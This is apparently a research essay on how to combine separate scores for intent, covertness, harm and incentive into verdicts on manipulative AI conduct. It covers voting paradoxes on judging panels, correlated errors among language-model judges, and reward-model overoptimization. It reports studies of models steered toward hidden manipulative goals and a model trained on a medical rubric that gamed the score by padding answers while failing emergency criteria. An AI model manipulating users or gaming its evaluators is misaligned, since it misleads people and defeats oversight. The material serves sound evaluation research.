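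The automated judge was another weak point. It was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set full of borderline ones. On a small sample of hard cases, experts agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance would predict, and agreed with laypeople even less. The judge's errors could hide a real link between cues and outcomes within conversations. The comparison between the two chat groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned participants at random and the gap in cue rates was large.

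The model's cue rate also depends on the participant. When another language model played that role, the rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to measure process and outcome separately. If the two had been closely linked, developers could have used a model's behaviour before release to estimate its effect on people.

This experiment does not test the four axes. An open appeal to guilt counts as a manipulative cue, so the cue rate doesn't measure covertness, and both chat groups faced a hidden goal. That goal came from the prompt, so the experiment reveals little about incentives in training or what the model would plan on its own. Belief change isn't the same as harm. The researchers call it "persuasive efficacy" because an honest argument can also change a belief, and for ethical reasons they avoided doing anyone real harm. Still, if attempts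 and results can diverge this easily, it would be rash to assume that scores as different as incentive and covertness rise and fall together.

Sometimes two axes do move together. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Those whose interface pointed out the model's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation shifted their beliefs 78% less towards the model's objective. Less covertness went with less influence here, whereas Krook argues that a label saying "this is an AI" may deepen trust. The difference may be that the interface gave people more information than such a label would, including how each tactic worked and what harm it might do.

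### When the rules agree

The choice of rule matters only when the four scores differ. If they all equal *t*, the lowest score, the highest score and any weighted average also equal *t*, so with every cut-off at 0.5, all the rules give the same verdict.

The rules can disagree only when the lowest score is below 0.5 and the highest is at or above it. That condition would hold in 7/8 of cases if the four scores were independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and would never hold if they were always equal.

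This makes past cases a poor guide to which rule is best. If hidden influence in a collection was nearly always planned, rewarded and harmful, every rule would look accurate, and a developer might pick the simplest. An optimizer would then produce cases missing from the collection, which score high on some measures and low on others, and the rules would give different verdicts on them.

### Scores that only give an order

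Adding scores also requires each scale to measure how much cases differ, and an ordinal scale gives only their order. A reviewer might be confident that one system planned its influence more than another did, without being able to say how much more. Intent scores are probably ordinal at best. Harm scores can sometimes measure the size of a difference, because money and days of illness come in real units.

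If only the order of the scores on each scale is meaningful, a reviewer can replace them with any others in the same order without losing information. Suppose conduct X scores 0.8 on intent and 0.2 on harm, while conduct Y scores 0.5 on intent and 0.4 on harm. X has the higher total, 1.0 to 0.9. Replacing every intent score with its square root preserves their order and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, but it gives Y the higher total, about 1.11 to 1.09.

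| | Intent | Harm | Total | √Intent | Harm | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.2 | **1.0** | 0.894 | 0.2 | 1.094 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.707 | 0.4 | **1.107** |

Y now has the higher total, even though we know nothing new about X or Y. A cut-off of 1.0 on the first total flags only X, and a cut-off of 1.1 on the second flags only Y.

Converting each axis to a range from 0 to 1, as the OECD handbook describes, doesn't help, because it fixes the ends of the scale but not the spacing between them. New weights won't always fix the problem either, because a weight stretches a whole scale evenly, while the square root spreads out the low scores and squeezes the high ones together. The geometric mean is slightly more robust. If harm has a true zero and only its unit is arbitrary, doubling every harm score multiplies every result by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't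 change. But an uneven stretch of the scale can still change it.

Rules with a cut-off on each axis can combine scores of such different kinds, as Alkire and Foster's count does, provided that each cut-off is rescaled along with its scores. If we replace the intent scores with their square roots, the intent cut-off of 0.5 becomes 0.707, and X and Y both still meet it. The same holds for the conjunctive and disjunctive rules, and for the rule that requires intent together with covertness or harm. The shorthand of comparing the lowest of the four scores with 0.5 fails once one axis is on a different scale.

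The verdict then depends entirely on where the cut-offs go, and there is no agreed threshold for intent. But setting one cut-off on each scale is easier than fixing the spacing of the whole scale. Reviewers can set the cut-off for intent by agreeing on an example of conduct that only just counts as intended.

If a scale has real units, taking square roots can be a serious proposal about what matters. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz discuss a view on which something's overall value is the sum of the square roots of its scores. A life with 49 units of pleasure and 49 of meaning then beats one with 100 of pleasure and none of meaning, by 14 to 10, though its plain total is 98 rather than 100. A gain on a dimension with a low score counts for more than an equal gain on one with a high score. They point out that the view assumes that ratios on each scale are meaningful and that dimensions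 can be compared with each other. If the scores were only ordinal, there would be no fact about whether the square roots or the original numbers were the right ones to add.

### Arrow's theorem with axes in place of voters

Perhaps a cleverer formula could work from the order on each axis alone. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no such formula can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. He was writing about voters who rank options, but the proof works equally well if each axis is a "voter" that ranks pieces of conduct. Arrow later wrote a book on decisions with several criteria with Hervé Raynaud, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden use the same analogy for words like "healthy". For manipulation, the conditions are:

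- The rule works for any combination of orders on the axes.
- It ranks every pair of cases, possibly as a tie, and never goes round in a circle.
- If one case scores higher than another on every axis, it ranks higher.
- The ranking of two cases depends only on how the axes order those two, and not on any third case.
- No single axis dominates, meaning that a higher score on it always brings a higher rank.

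No rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more cases to rank. For example, three messages from one system all have the same incentive score, so incentive doesn't affect how they rank against each other.

| Message | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Ranking P, Q and R by a majority of axes gives a circular ranking, because P is above Q on intent and harm, Q is above R on intent and covertness, and R is above P on covertness and harm.

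The general proof starts with a group of axes that settles the ranking whenever its members agree, and shows that a smaller group could have settled it. Suppose intent and covertness together have this power, whatever the order on harm. Q is higher than R on both, so Q ranks above R. If P also ranks above R, the ranking has followed intent alone, because R is higher than P on the other two axes. Otherwise, P ranks below Q, because Q ranks above R. But Q is higher than P only on covertness, so the ranking has followed covertness alone. A further step extends this power from one pair to every pair, and one axis then dominates. The process can always start, because the third condition gives this power to all the axes together.

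The third condition assumes that every axis is part of what makes conduct manipulative. Hedden and Muñoz defend a stronger version for value, on which one thing is better overall than another if it is better on one dimension and at least as good on all the others. They define a dimension as a genuine and distinct respect in which things can be good or bad and that affects overall value. They warn that something merely correlated with a dimension may not be one itself.

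Incentive might not belong in a total that measures how manipulative a message is. If two systems send the same message with the same plan, equally covertly and with the same effect, but training rewarded only one of them for it, it seems odd to call that system's message more manipulative. This suggests that incentive is a cause or warning sign of manipulation rather than part of it. Similarly, a doctor asks about family history but doesn't count it as part of how ill the patient is.

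Every way around Arrow's theorem gives up one of the conditions or adds information:

- **Let one axis dominate.** A regulator could rank by harm and use the other axes only to break ties. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem*, which extends the theorem to people who each judge by several dimensions, proposes hierarchies of this type as one possible procedure. The drawback is that a tiny difference in harm outweighs any difference in covertness.
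- **Leave some pairs unranked.** The rule ranks one case above another only when no axis points the other way. It can't rank any two of P, Q and R.
- **Let third cases matter.** Adding up each case's position on every axis gives a complete ranking. But a developer might then be able to move its system below a rival's by entering a third system in the comparison.
- **Assume that the axes rarely conflict.** If they move together closely enough, circles never arise. An optimizer makes that assumption unsafe.
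- **Measure more than order.** If differences on one axis are comparable with differences on another, a weighted sum becomes available again.

*Multidimensional welfare aggregation* finds the same dependence for human welfare, where attractive procedures exist only under certain assumptions about how measurable and comparable the dimensions are. Measuring a single axis better may not be enough. According to *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya shows that plausible-looking conditions contradict one another when dimensions have different types of scale, for example when some are ordinal and others have meaningful differences. Measuring harm in real units while only ranking intent would create this kind of mixture. The same article argues that the theorem doesn't make such comparisons impossible, and its solution leaves a very wide range of methods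 open.

A prohibition can avoid much of this trouble because it needs a verdict on each case, not a ranking. A rule with cut-offs uses information that an order alone lacks, and it can flag two messages without implying which is worse. Arrow's problem returns when someone needs a ranking, for example to set larger fines for worse cases. A different impossibility result, by List and Pettit, applies when several judges vote on the yes-or-no questions.

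### Reporting a profile

Akbulut and colleagues prefer to give each model a profile of separate results rather than "uninterpretable singular numerical scores". Their data support this, because a single score for Gemini 3 Pro would have hidden that a large rise in manipulative cues had little effect on the results in public policy, and that performance in one domain poorly predicted performance in another.

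But a profile can also be hard to use. Four outcome measures in three domains under two kinds of steering give 24 comparisons with the cards, not counting breakdowns by country or cue. Readers who disagree about whether the model is safe to release can each point to different entries for support. A developer who releases the model has still combined the entries somehow, without writing down the rule.

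Publishing the profile with a cut-off for each entry would make the rule visible without requiring the scores to be added. The entries should also include their baselines, since odds ratios alone don't show how many people's beliefs changed.

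## What happens when several judges score the same case?

Judges can accept the same rule and cut-offs and still disagree about the facts of a case. Suppose three judges apply the conjunctive rule to one system's conduct, and all three think that training gave the system an incentive. But Judge 1 doubts that the system planned its influence, Judge 2 doubts that it hid anything important, and Judge 3 doubts that it did enough harm.

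| | Intent | Covertness | Harm | Incentive | Manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Under a conclusion-based procedure, each judge applies the rule independently and the panel adopts the majority verdict. Each of the three judges finds an axis missing, so the panel permits the conduct. Under a premise-based procedure, the judges vote on each axis and derive the verdict from those votes. A majority finds each axis present, so the panel flags the conduct even though none of its members considers it manipulative.

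The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes their example of three judges hearing a contract dispute. The defendant is liable only if the contract forbade a certain action and she did it. One judge accepts both points, and the other two each accept a different one. Each point therefore has majority support, but only one judge finds her liable. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit coined the broader term "discursive dilemma" because any group that needs a common position on several connected questions can face the same problem.

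*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example with the same pattern as the manipulation panel. Three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the purchase even though two of the three accept each condition.

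The disjunctive rule produces the opposite conflict. If Judge 1 finds only intent, Judge 2 only covertness and Judge 3 only harm, all three flag the conduct. But no axis has more than one vote, so the premise-based procedure does not flag it.

This can even happen within one axis. Under the broad definition of covertness that Franklin and colleagues favour, any of three kinds of unawareness is enough. Three judges could all find the influence covert, each because of a different kind, even though two of the three judges reject each kind. So a panel that votes premise by premise also has to decide how finely to divide the premises.

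### Why no voting rule avoids the conflict

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. They considered any procedure that turns the judges' answers into answers for the panel, and they held the panel to the same standards of rationality as each judge. It must answer every question, never accept both a statement and its negation, and accept whatever follows from what it has already accepted. They then set three conditions for the procedure:

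- **Universal domain:** it works for any combination of answers, as long as each judge's own answers are rational in this sense.
- **Anonymity:** it doesn't matter which judge gave which set of answers.
- **Systematicity:** the panel's answer to a question depends only on the judges' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

No procedure can satisfy all of these conditions. The proof is short for three judges. Suppose they all find intent and incentive, so the verdict depends on covertness and harm. Judge 1 finds both, Judge 2 finds only covertness and Judge 3 finds only harm. Three statements then have two supporters each: that the influence was covert, that it was harmful and that it wasn't manipulation. By anonymity and systematicity, the panel must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself, because influence that meets all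 four criteria is manipulation. If it rejects them, it has to accept that the influence was manipulation while denying that it was covert or harmful, and manipulation requires both.

A later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Christian List does not require all questions to be treated alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they required only that each answer depend on the votes on that question and that unanimous answers stand. For sets of questions as connected as the court's, the only procedure that meets these conditions is to let one judge decide everything. Arrow's theorem, at least for rankings without ties, follows from this result.

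Panels do reach verdicts, so they must give up at least one condition, and the easiest to give up is systematicity. A premise-based panel does this by never voting on the verdict. A panel could also accept the judges' verdict and withdraw one of its findings on the axes. In the opening example, though, the panel cannot tell from the votes whether to withdraw its finding on intent, covertness or harm. List and Pettit also warn that people may disagree about which questions are the premises.

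One way to give up anonymity is to let a chair settle cases where the findings and the verdict conflict, perhaps subject to appeal. This is workable, but it makes the choice of chair very important.

The panel could instead hope that the conflict never arises, which is guaranteed if the judges can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. With an odd number of judges, the majority's answers are then those of the middle judge. Judges who differ only in strictness would line up this way. The judges in the opening example can't, because each of the three lone dissenters would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

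Finally, a panel can leave some questions unanswered. If there are *k* questions and the panel accepts an answer only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the judges support it, its answers will never conflict. Four axes and a verdict make five questions, so each answer needs the support of more than 80% of the judges, which means a panel of three must be unanimous. In the opening example, the three judges would find that there was an incentive and that the conduct wasn't manipulation, and say nothing about the other three axes. List and Pettit think that most groups working this way would get nothing done. When the panel is applying a prohibition, the more likely result is that the conduct is allowed, since a regulator usually can't punish conduct without a finding against it.

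### Overruling a unanimous panel

Overruling a majority of the judges may be tolerable, but overruling all of them looks much worse. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, studied when a panel that decides each premise separately can reach a verdict that every judge rejects.

The conjunctive rule has a simple remedy, which is to require more than three quarters of the judges to find each of the four axes. On a panel of nine, that means seven votes. At most two judges then doubt any one axis, so at most eight doubt anything, and at least one judge thinks the conduct manipulative. (The other eight may still disagree with the verdict, so the remedy is rather thin.)

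The count of three has no such remedy. Suppose Judge 1 finds intent and covertness, Judge 2 finds covertness and harm, and Judge 3 finds intent and harm. Each judge finds only two axes and permits the conduct, but three axes have a majority, so the panel flags it. Requiring unanimity on each axis creates the opposite problem. In the opening example, each judge found three axes and would flag the conduct under the count of three, but incentive is the only axis all of them found, so the panel permits it. Nehring proves that this problem affects every counting rule for four or more features, except those that require only one feature or all of them. Under the affected rules, any procedure that decides each feature separately will overrule a unanimous panel in some case, unless one judge dictates the result.

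The rule that requires intent together with covertness or harm does better, though its verdicts on single cases don't show this. By Nehring's classification, it is one of the few simple rules under which majority voting on each axis never overrules a unanimous panel. If all the judges flag the conduct, they all find intent and each finds covertness or harm, so on a panel with an odd number of judges, at least one of those two must have a majority. If all the judges permit the conduct, intent can't have a majority alongside covertness or harm, because any two majorities share at least one judge, who would have found both and flagged the conduct.

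Giving each axis to a different judge might reduce stampeding, but it can also create a conflict between the panel's verdict and the judges' own views. Suppose a specialist on intent finds that the system planned its influence but privately thinks it did no harm, while a specialist on harm finds harm but privately thinks it was an accident. Under the conjunctive rule, both would permit the conduct, yet the panel flags it if the other axes aren't in dispute. Nehring shows that separate specialists create this possibility under any rule in which finding an extra feature can never turn a flag into a permit.

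Overruling a unanimous panel may not always be a mistake. Nehring's main example is an investment that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One partner gives the first event a 90% chance and the second 10%, while the other believes the reverse. Each puts the chance of success at 9% and expects to lose money. But if they average their estimates for each event, they get 50% for each, which makes the chance of success 25%, so they should invest.

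Nehring thinks the partners should follow their shared opinion and refuse if the money is their own. If they are trustees investing for a child, he thinks the 25% may be the better guide. Their opinions then matter only as evidence about the two events. When the events are independent, it shouldn't matter which trustee holds which doubt.

A panel that judges an AI system on the public's behalf is more like the trustees, which supports the premise-based verdict in the opening example. But the argument is strongest when the premises are separate matters, and the four axes often aren't, since judges may infer intent from covertness. Nehring also assumes that the judges know each other's opinions and have nothing left to discuss, whereas a real panel that unanimously rejects the verdict its findings imply has good reason to keep talking. If the conflict remains after more discussion, a regulator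 would struggle to defend a large fine for conduct that no judge considered manipulative.

Nehring describes one procedure that always respects unanimity. It chooses the set of answers whose least popular answer has as much support as possible. In the opening example, this procedure permits the conduct but doesn't settle which of the three disputed axes to reject, or how many. It also lets votes on one axis change the finding on another. In Nehring's example of a seven-member court, two judges change their minds about whether the defendant had a duty of care, and the court's finding on negligence reverses although no judge's opinion about negligence has changed.

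### Which procedure is more accurate?

If there is a right answer about whether conduct was manipulative, procedures can be compared by how often they reach it. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions*, conclude that the premise-based procedure is always better at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons, and usually better at reaching the right verdict for any reason.

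The model that Bovens and Rabinowicz set out in *Democracy and Argument* concerns a university that grants tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. Every voter has the same chance of being right on each question, and all their errors are independent. Extending the model to four axes is straightforward. Suppose each judge is right about each axis with probability 0.8. The chance that at least two of three judges are right about one axis is

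0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If the conduct has all four features, a premise-based panel flags it only if it gets every axis right, which happens with probability 0.896⁴, or about 64%. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each judge recognizes all four features with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the chance that at least two of the three do is about 37%. The table also shows how often each procedure wrongly flags conduct that lacks exactly one feature.

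| Judges | Caught, premise-based | Caught, conclusion-based | Wrongly flagged, premise-based | Wrongly flagged, conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 64% | 37% | 7.5% | 2.9% |
| 9 | 92% | 29% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Adding judges makes the conclusion-based procedure worse at catching manipulation. Majority voting amplifies the typical judge's tendency, and here a judge usually misses at least one of the four features and so votes that there was no manipulation. More judges would help only if each were right about each feature more than 84% of the time.

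The conclusion-based procedure produces fewer false accusations, so the better choice depends on how common manipulation is and how bad each error would be. Suppose every case before a panel of three either has all four features or lacks exactly one. The premise-based procedure is then right more often if over 14% of the cases have all four. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed case, it is the better choice only if over 62% do. Bovens and Rabinowicz similarly find that the conclusion-based procedure does best with small panels, less competent voters and few candidates who meet the standard.

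They attribute its advantage to a greater chance of being right by mistake. If conduct is harmful but not covert, a judge who thinks it is covert but harmless will still correctly permit it. This may not matter to a regulator who only needs a verdict, but a developer who has to fix the system needs to know which findings are right. Even the premise-based panel isn't very good at getting every finding right. When one feature is missing, three judges reach the right verdict about 93% of the time but get all four axes right only 64% of the time.

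Under the disjunctive rule, a premise-based panel wrongly flags conduct with none of the four features 36% of the time, and a conclusion-based panel does so 63% of the time. An organization that uses this rule as a strict first filter should therefore have its judges vote on each axis, because voting directly on the verdict would flag most innocent conduct.

### Averaging the scores

So far the judges have voted yes or no, which throws away the size of each score. With a weighted score, a panel can average instead. Suppose three judges score the same conduct like this, with equal weights and a cut-off of 0.5:

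| | Intent | Covertness | Harm | Incentive | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Judge 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Judge 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.825 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.575 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | see below |

The panel can average the judges' scores on each axis and then weight the averages, or it can weight each judge's scores and then average the totals. Both methods give 0.575. With fixed weights, they always give the same result because they add the same numbers in a different order, so this kind of score seems to avoid the discursive dilemma.

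The problem comes back if the panel turns each judge's total into a verdict before combining them. Judges 1 and 2 have totals below the cut-off and permit the conduct, so a majority permits what the average flags. To keep the benefit of averaging, the panel has to average the numbers first and apply the cut-off only to the result.

Other formulas need other kinds of average. If the rule multiplies numbers, as the two investors did with their probabilities, the ordinary mean gives different results depending on whether the averaging or the multiplying comes first. The geometric mean gives the same result either way. Nehring notes that the geometric mean of 90% and 10% is 30%, so the investors would get 30% for each event and 9% for both, which is what each of them already believed.

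The order also matters when the panel uses medians. The median of the three totals is 0.45, so the panel permits the conduct. If the panel takes the median on each axis first and then weights the results, it gets 0.525 and flags the conduct.

The median is still attractive because one unusual judge can't move it far. If two judges give totals of 0.6 and the third gives 0.1, the mean is about 0.43 and the median is 0.6. Conduct can therefore get a permit under the mean because one judge badly underestimates it, while the median requires at least two judges to be wrong. If one judge is much weaker than the others, the mean would be easier for an optimizer to satisfy. But the median also ignores a single judge whose high score is correct, as Judge 3's may be in the table.

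Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DLawBench*, measured how much the choice between the median and the mean matters. They tested language models as lawyers interviewing a simulated client, had three other language models score the results, and used the median score. They compared this with the mean across 168,383 sets of three scores. On the two measures that required the most professional judgement, using the mean instead would have moved about half of the scores by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to change the verdict on anything close to a cut-off.

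When two judges score 1 and the third scores 0, the mean is about 0.67, a score that none of them gave. Zhang and colleagues prefer the median here because it matches the score of the two who agree. With yes-or-no votes and a cut-off of 0.5, the mean and the median give the same verdict, so the choice matters only for graded scores or a different cut-off.

### Panels of language models

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and adding more to a panel is cheap. Going from three judges to nine would raise the premise-based panel's success rate from 64% to 92%, based on the figures above. But those figures depend on the judges making independent mistakes.

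Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested that assumption with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli recorded which of 1,000 items each model got wrong and calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of models were correlated. The average correlation was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

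9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Simulated judges with the same individual error rates who voted independently were right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

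Adding more judges would barely have helped. Five models gave 1.96 effective votes, and at this level of correlation the formula gives at most about 2.6, however many models are added. Giving better judges more weight, or estimating each judge's error pattern, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. The panel was still wrong on about 9% of the items on which all nine models agreed.

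None of these tasks involved manipulation, and newer models may make different mistakes. Results were more encouraging when Zhang and colleagues had legal experts check 422 narrow yes-or-no items, such as whether a memo had addressed a particular point. The panel matched the experts' majority 95.5% of the time. The question of whether a system revealed a particular fact to its overseer seems similarly narrow, but the question of whether it intended the influence doesn't.

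Correlated errors weaken the case for large panels and make the choice of procedure less important. If the judges always made the same mistakes, nine would be no more accurate than one, and the two procedures would always give the same verdict. Against an optimizer, shared mistakes are the more serious problem, because conduct that one model wrongly permits is likely to be permitted by the others too. A developer would probably gain more from adding one judge that works differently, such as a person, than from adding several more language models.

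### Voting for the verdict one wants

The comparison of accuracy also assumed that judges vote honestly, but under the premise-based procedure, a judge who cares mainly about the verdict has a reason not to. In the opening example, Judge 1 believes that the conduct wasn't manipulation, because the system didn't plan its influence. If she votes honestly on every axis, the panel flags the conduct. If she also votes against covertness, which she believes was present, covertness loses its majority and the panel permits the conduct. Judges 2 and 3 could do the same. Under the conclusion-based procedure, none of them would gain by lying, because an honest vote already counts towards the verdict they want.

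Dietrich and List (2007) found that premise-based voting is safe from such tactics only when the judges care about the panel reaching the right findings on the premises. If the judges care only about the verdict, each one votes on the axes in whatever way supports her conclusion, so the two procedures produce the same verdicts. The premise-based procedure then loses its extra accuracy, and readers can no longer tell from the panel's published findings what its members think about each axis.

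This risk seems serious when panel members have strong views about a particular company or about AI in general. It may be smaller if judges must explain each vote in writing, or if they score the axes without knowing the rule that combines them. Averaging carries the same risk, because a judge can pull the mean towards her preferred verdict by exaggerating her scores.

Whoever chooses the procedure may have more influence than any judge. Under the conjunctive rule, the premise-based procedure flags everything the conclusion-based procedure flags, because if a majority of judges each find all four features, then every feature has a majority. With three independent judges who are each right about each feature 80% of the time, only the premise-based procedure flags the conduct in about 28% of the cases that have all four features. If nobody has declared the procedure in advance, a chair who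 has seen the votes can decide any of those cases either way by choosing the procedure, and can defend either choice as a normal way to run a panel.

Even before seeing any votes, a developer that sets up its own review panel can expect fewer flags from the conclusion-based procedure if the rule is conjunctive, and from the premise-based procedure if the rule is disjunctive. Anyone who writes a rule for combining the four scores should therefore specify who votes on what, whether the panel uses the mean or the median, and at which step it applies the cut-off. Publishing the judges' votes on each axis alongside their individual verdicts would let outsiders see when the two procedures disagreed.

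## Do vetoes hold up when a system is trained against them?

The comparisons of rules so far have relied mostly on invented scores and prices. Several research groups have trained AI models against combined scores and measured the results. This is better evidence, but nearly all of it concerns the quality of answers or images. Of the training experiments below, only the one by Williams, Carroll and colleagues used a setting where manipulating people was rewarded.

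In these experiments a veto blocks reward, not permission.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

A reward model only approximates people's judgement. Training a language model against it usually improves the answers for a while. After that, the score often keeps rising while the true quality of the answers starts to fall, which researchers call overoptimization.

To see whether training a language model against a reward model improves its answers, researchers need to know the answers' true quality, and asking people about every answer is expensive. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues therefore introduced a large "gold" reward model as a substitute for people. It labels pairs of answers, and the researchers train much smaller reward models on those labels. They then train a language model against the small reward models and check how the gold model scores its answers.

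Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this set-up to compare ways of combining several reward models. They trained five on the same data from different random starting points, and combined their rewards *R*₁ to *R*₅ in three ways:

- the mean, (*R*₁ + … + *R*₅) / 5
- the worst case, min(*R*₁, …, *R*₅)
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, λ times the variance of the five rewards.

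Taking the minimum reward resembles a veto, because four high rewards can't make up for one low one. If one reward model wrongly gives an answer a very high reward, the mean goes up, but the minimum doesn't as long as another model scores the answer correctly.

Human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time, so Coste and colleagues also ran versions in which they made 25% of the labels wrong. Their first optimization method generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, this method overoptimized the mean but not the worst case or the penalized mean. All three combinations beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with the partly wrong set.

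Reinforcement learning was a harder test. The worst case reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for drifting from the original model:

reward = *R*(*q*, *a*) − β log( π(*a*|*q*) / π₀(*a*|*q*) )

Here π₀(*a*|*q*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *a* to question *q*, and π(*a*|*q*) is the same probability for the model in training. The penalty is large for answers the original model would rarely give. With β at 0.01, using the worst-case score prevented overoptimization without notably reducing the quality of answers. Preventing it with a single reward model required a β twenty times as large, and answer quality fell.

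This is encouraging for rules that use the lowest score, but the five reward models were all meant to measure the same thing, unlike the separate scores for intent, covertness, harm and incentive. Because the models were trained on the same data, they might also share mistakes, as Kohli's nine language models did.

Also in 2023, Ted Moskovitz and colleagues's paper *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* compared weighted composites of reward models with constraints on the individual models' scores. A constraint is similar to a veto because it limits one score, and the other scores can't make up for breaking that limit.

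Developers often respond to overoptimization by repeating the process with fresh labels, a new reward model and more training. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four such rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. They compared using only the newest reward model, the mean of the rewards from all rounds' models, the minimum of those rewards, and a single model made by averaging the models' parameters. These methods performed similarly, and Wolf and colleagues suggest choosing among them by how much compute they need. Training each new reward model on the labels from every round helped more. The mean and the minimum came close to matching that approach when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, so the way of combining scores may matter more when the scorers are better.

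Some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method. Wolf and colleagues also found that a badly overoptimized language model was hard to repair with further training, and that restarting each round from the original model was more reliable. A developer who adds a veto only after a system has learned to exploit its reward might face the same difficulty.

### A medical checklist, added up

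For tasks without an answer key, developers increasingly train on rubrics, which are checklists of criteria. Another language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the results usually go into a weighted sum. If *s*ᵢ is 1 when the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 when it doesn't, and *w*ᵢ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

(A criterion for something to avoid has a negative weight and counts only in the top sum. Rewards stay between 0 and 1.)

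*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of what this sum does under training. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of points the model earns on detailed checklists like those it was trained on. Appropriateness is its score on criteria written by practising physicians and not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both.

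Training against the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Two language models compared answers without seeing any checklist, and both more often chose those from the model without this training, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in 94%.

This happens because a weighted sum gives each criterion a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. If their weights are equal, a reminder to drink water adds as much to the score as the right decision about whether the patient needs an ambulance. A model that often gets that decision wrong can make up the points with easy advice. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

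This incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without saying anything useful about it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A developer could check a manipulation score the same way, by changing one feature of some sample conduct and measuring how the total changes.

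The proposed remedy sorts the criteria into two to five groups. For medical triage, these cover ruling out emergencies, working out what is wrong and deciding what the patient should do next. A group earns its weight only if the answer respects every criterion in it:

*R* = Σ *W*ₖ*S*ₖ / Σ *W*ₖ, where *S*ₖ = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … for the criteria in group *k*

Each *q* is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *W*ₖ is the total weight of the group. One failure therefore reduces the group's reward to zero. The full method also rewrites each group as a single description with a failure clause. If the answer does what the clause describes, such as delaying urgent care, the group earns no reward, whatever else the answer contains.

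| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, changed weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One group for everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |
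| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Changing the weights didn't help, and neither did making the answers 42% shorter. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The wording of the criteria and the training method stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the rule for combining scores was part of the problem.

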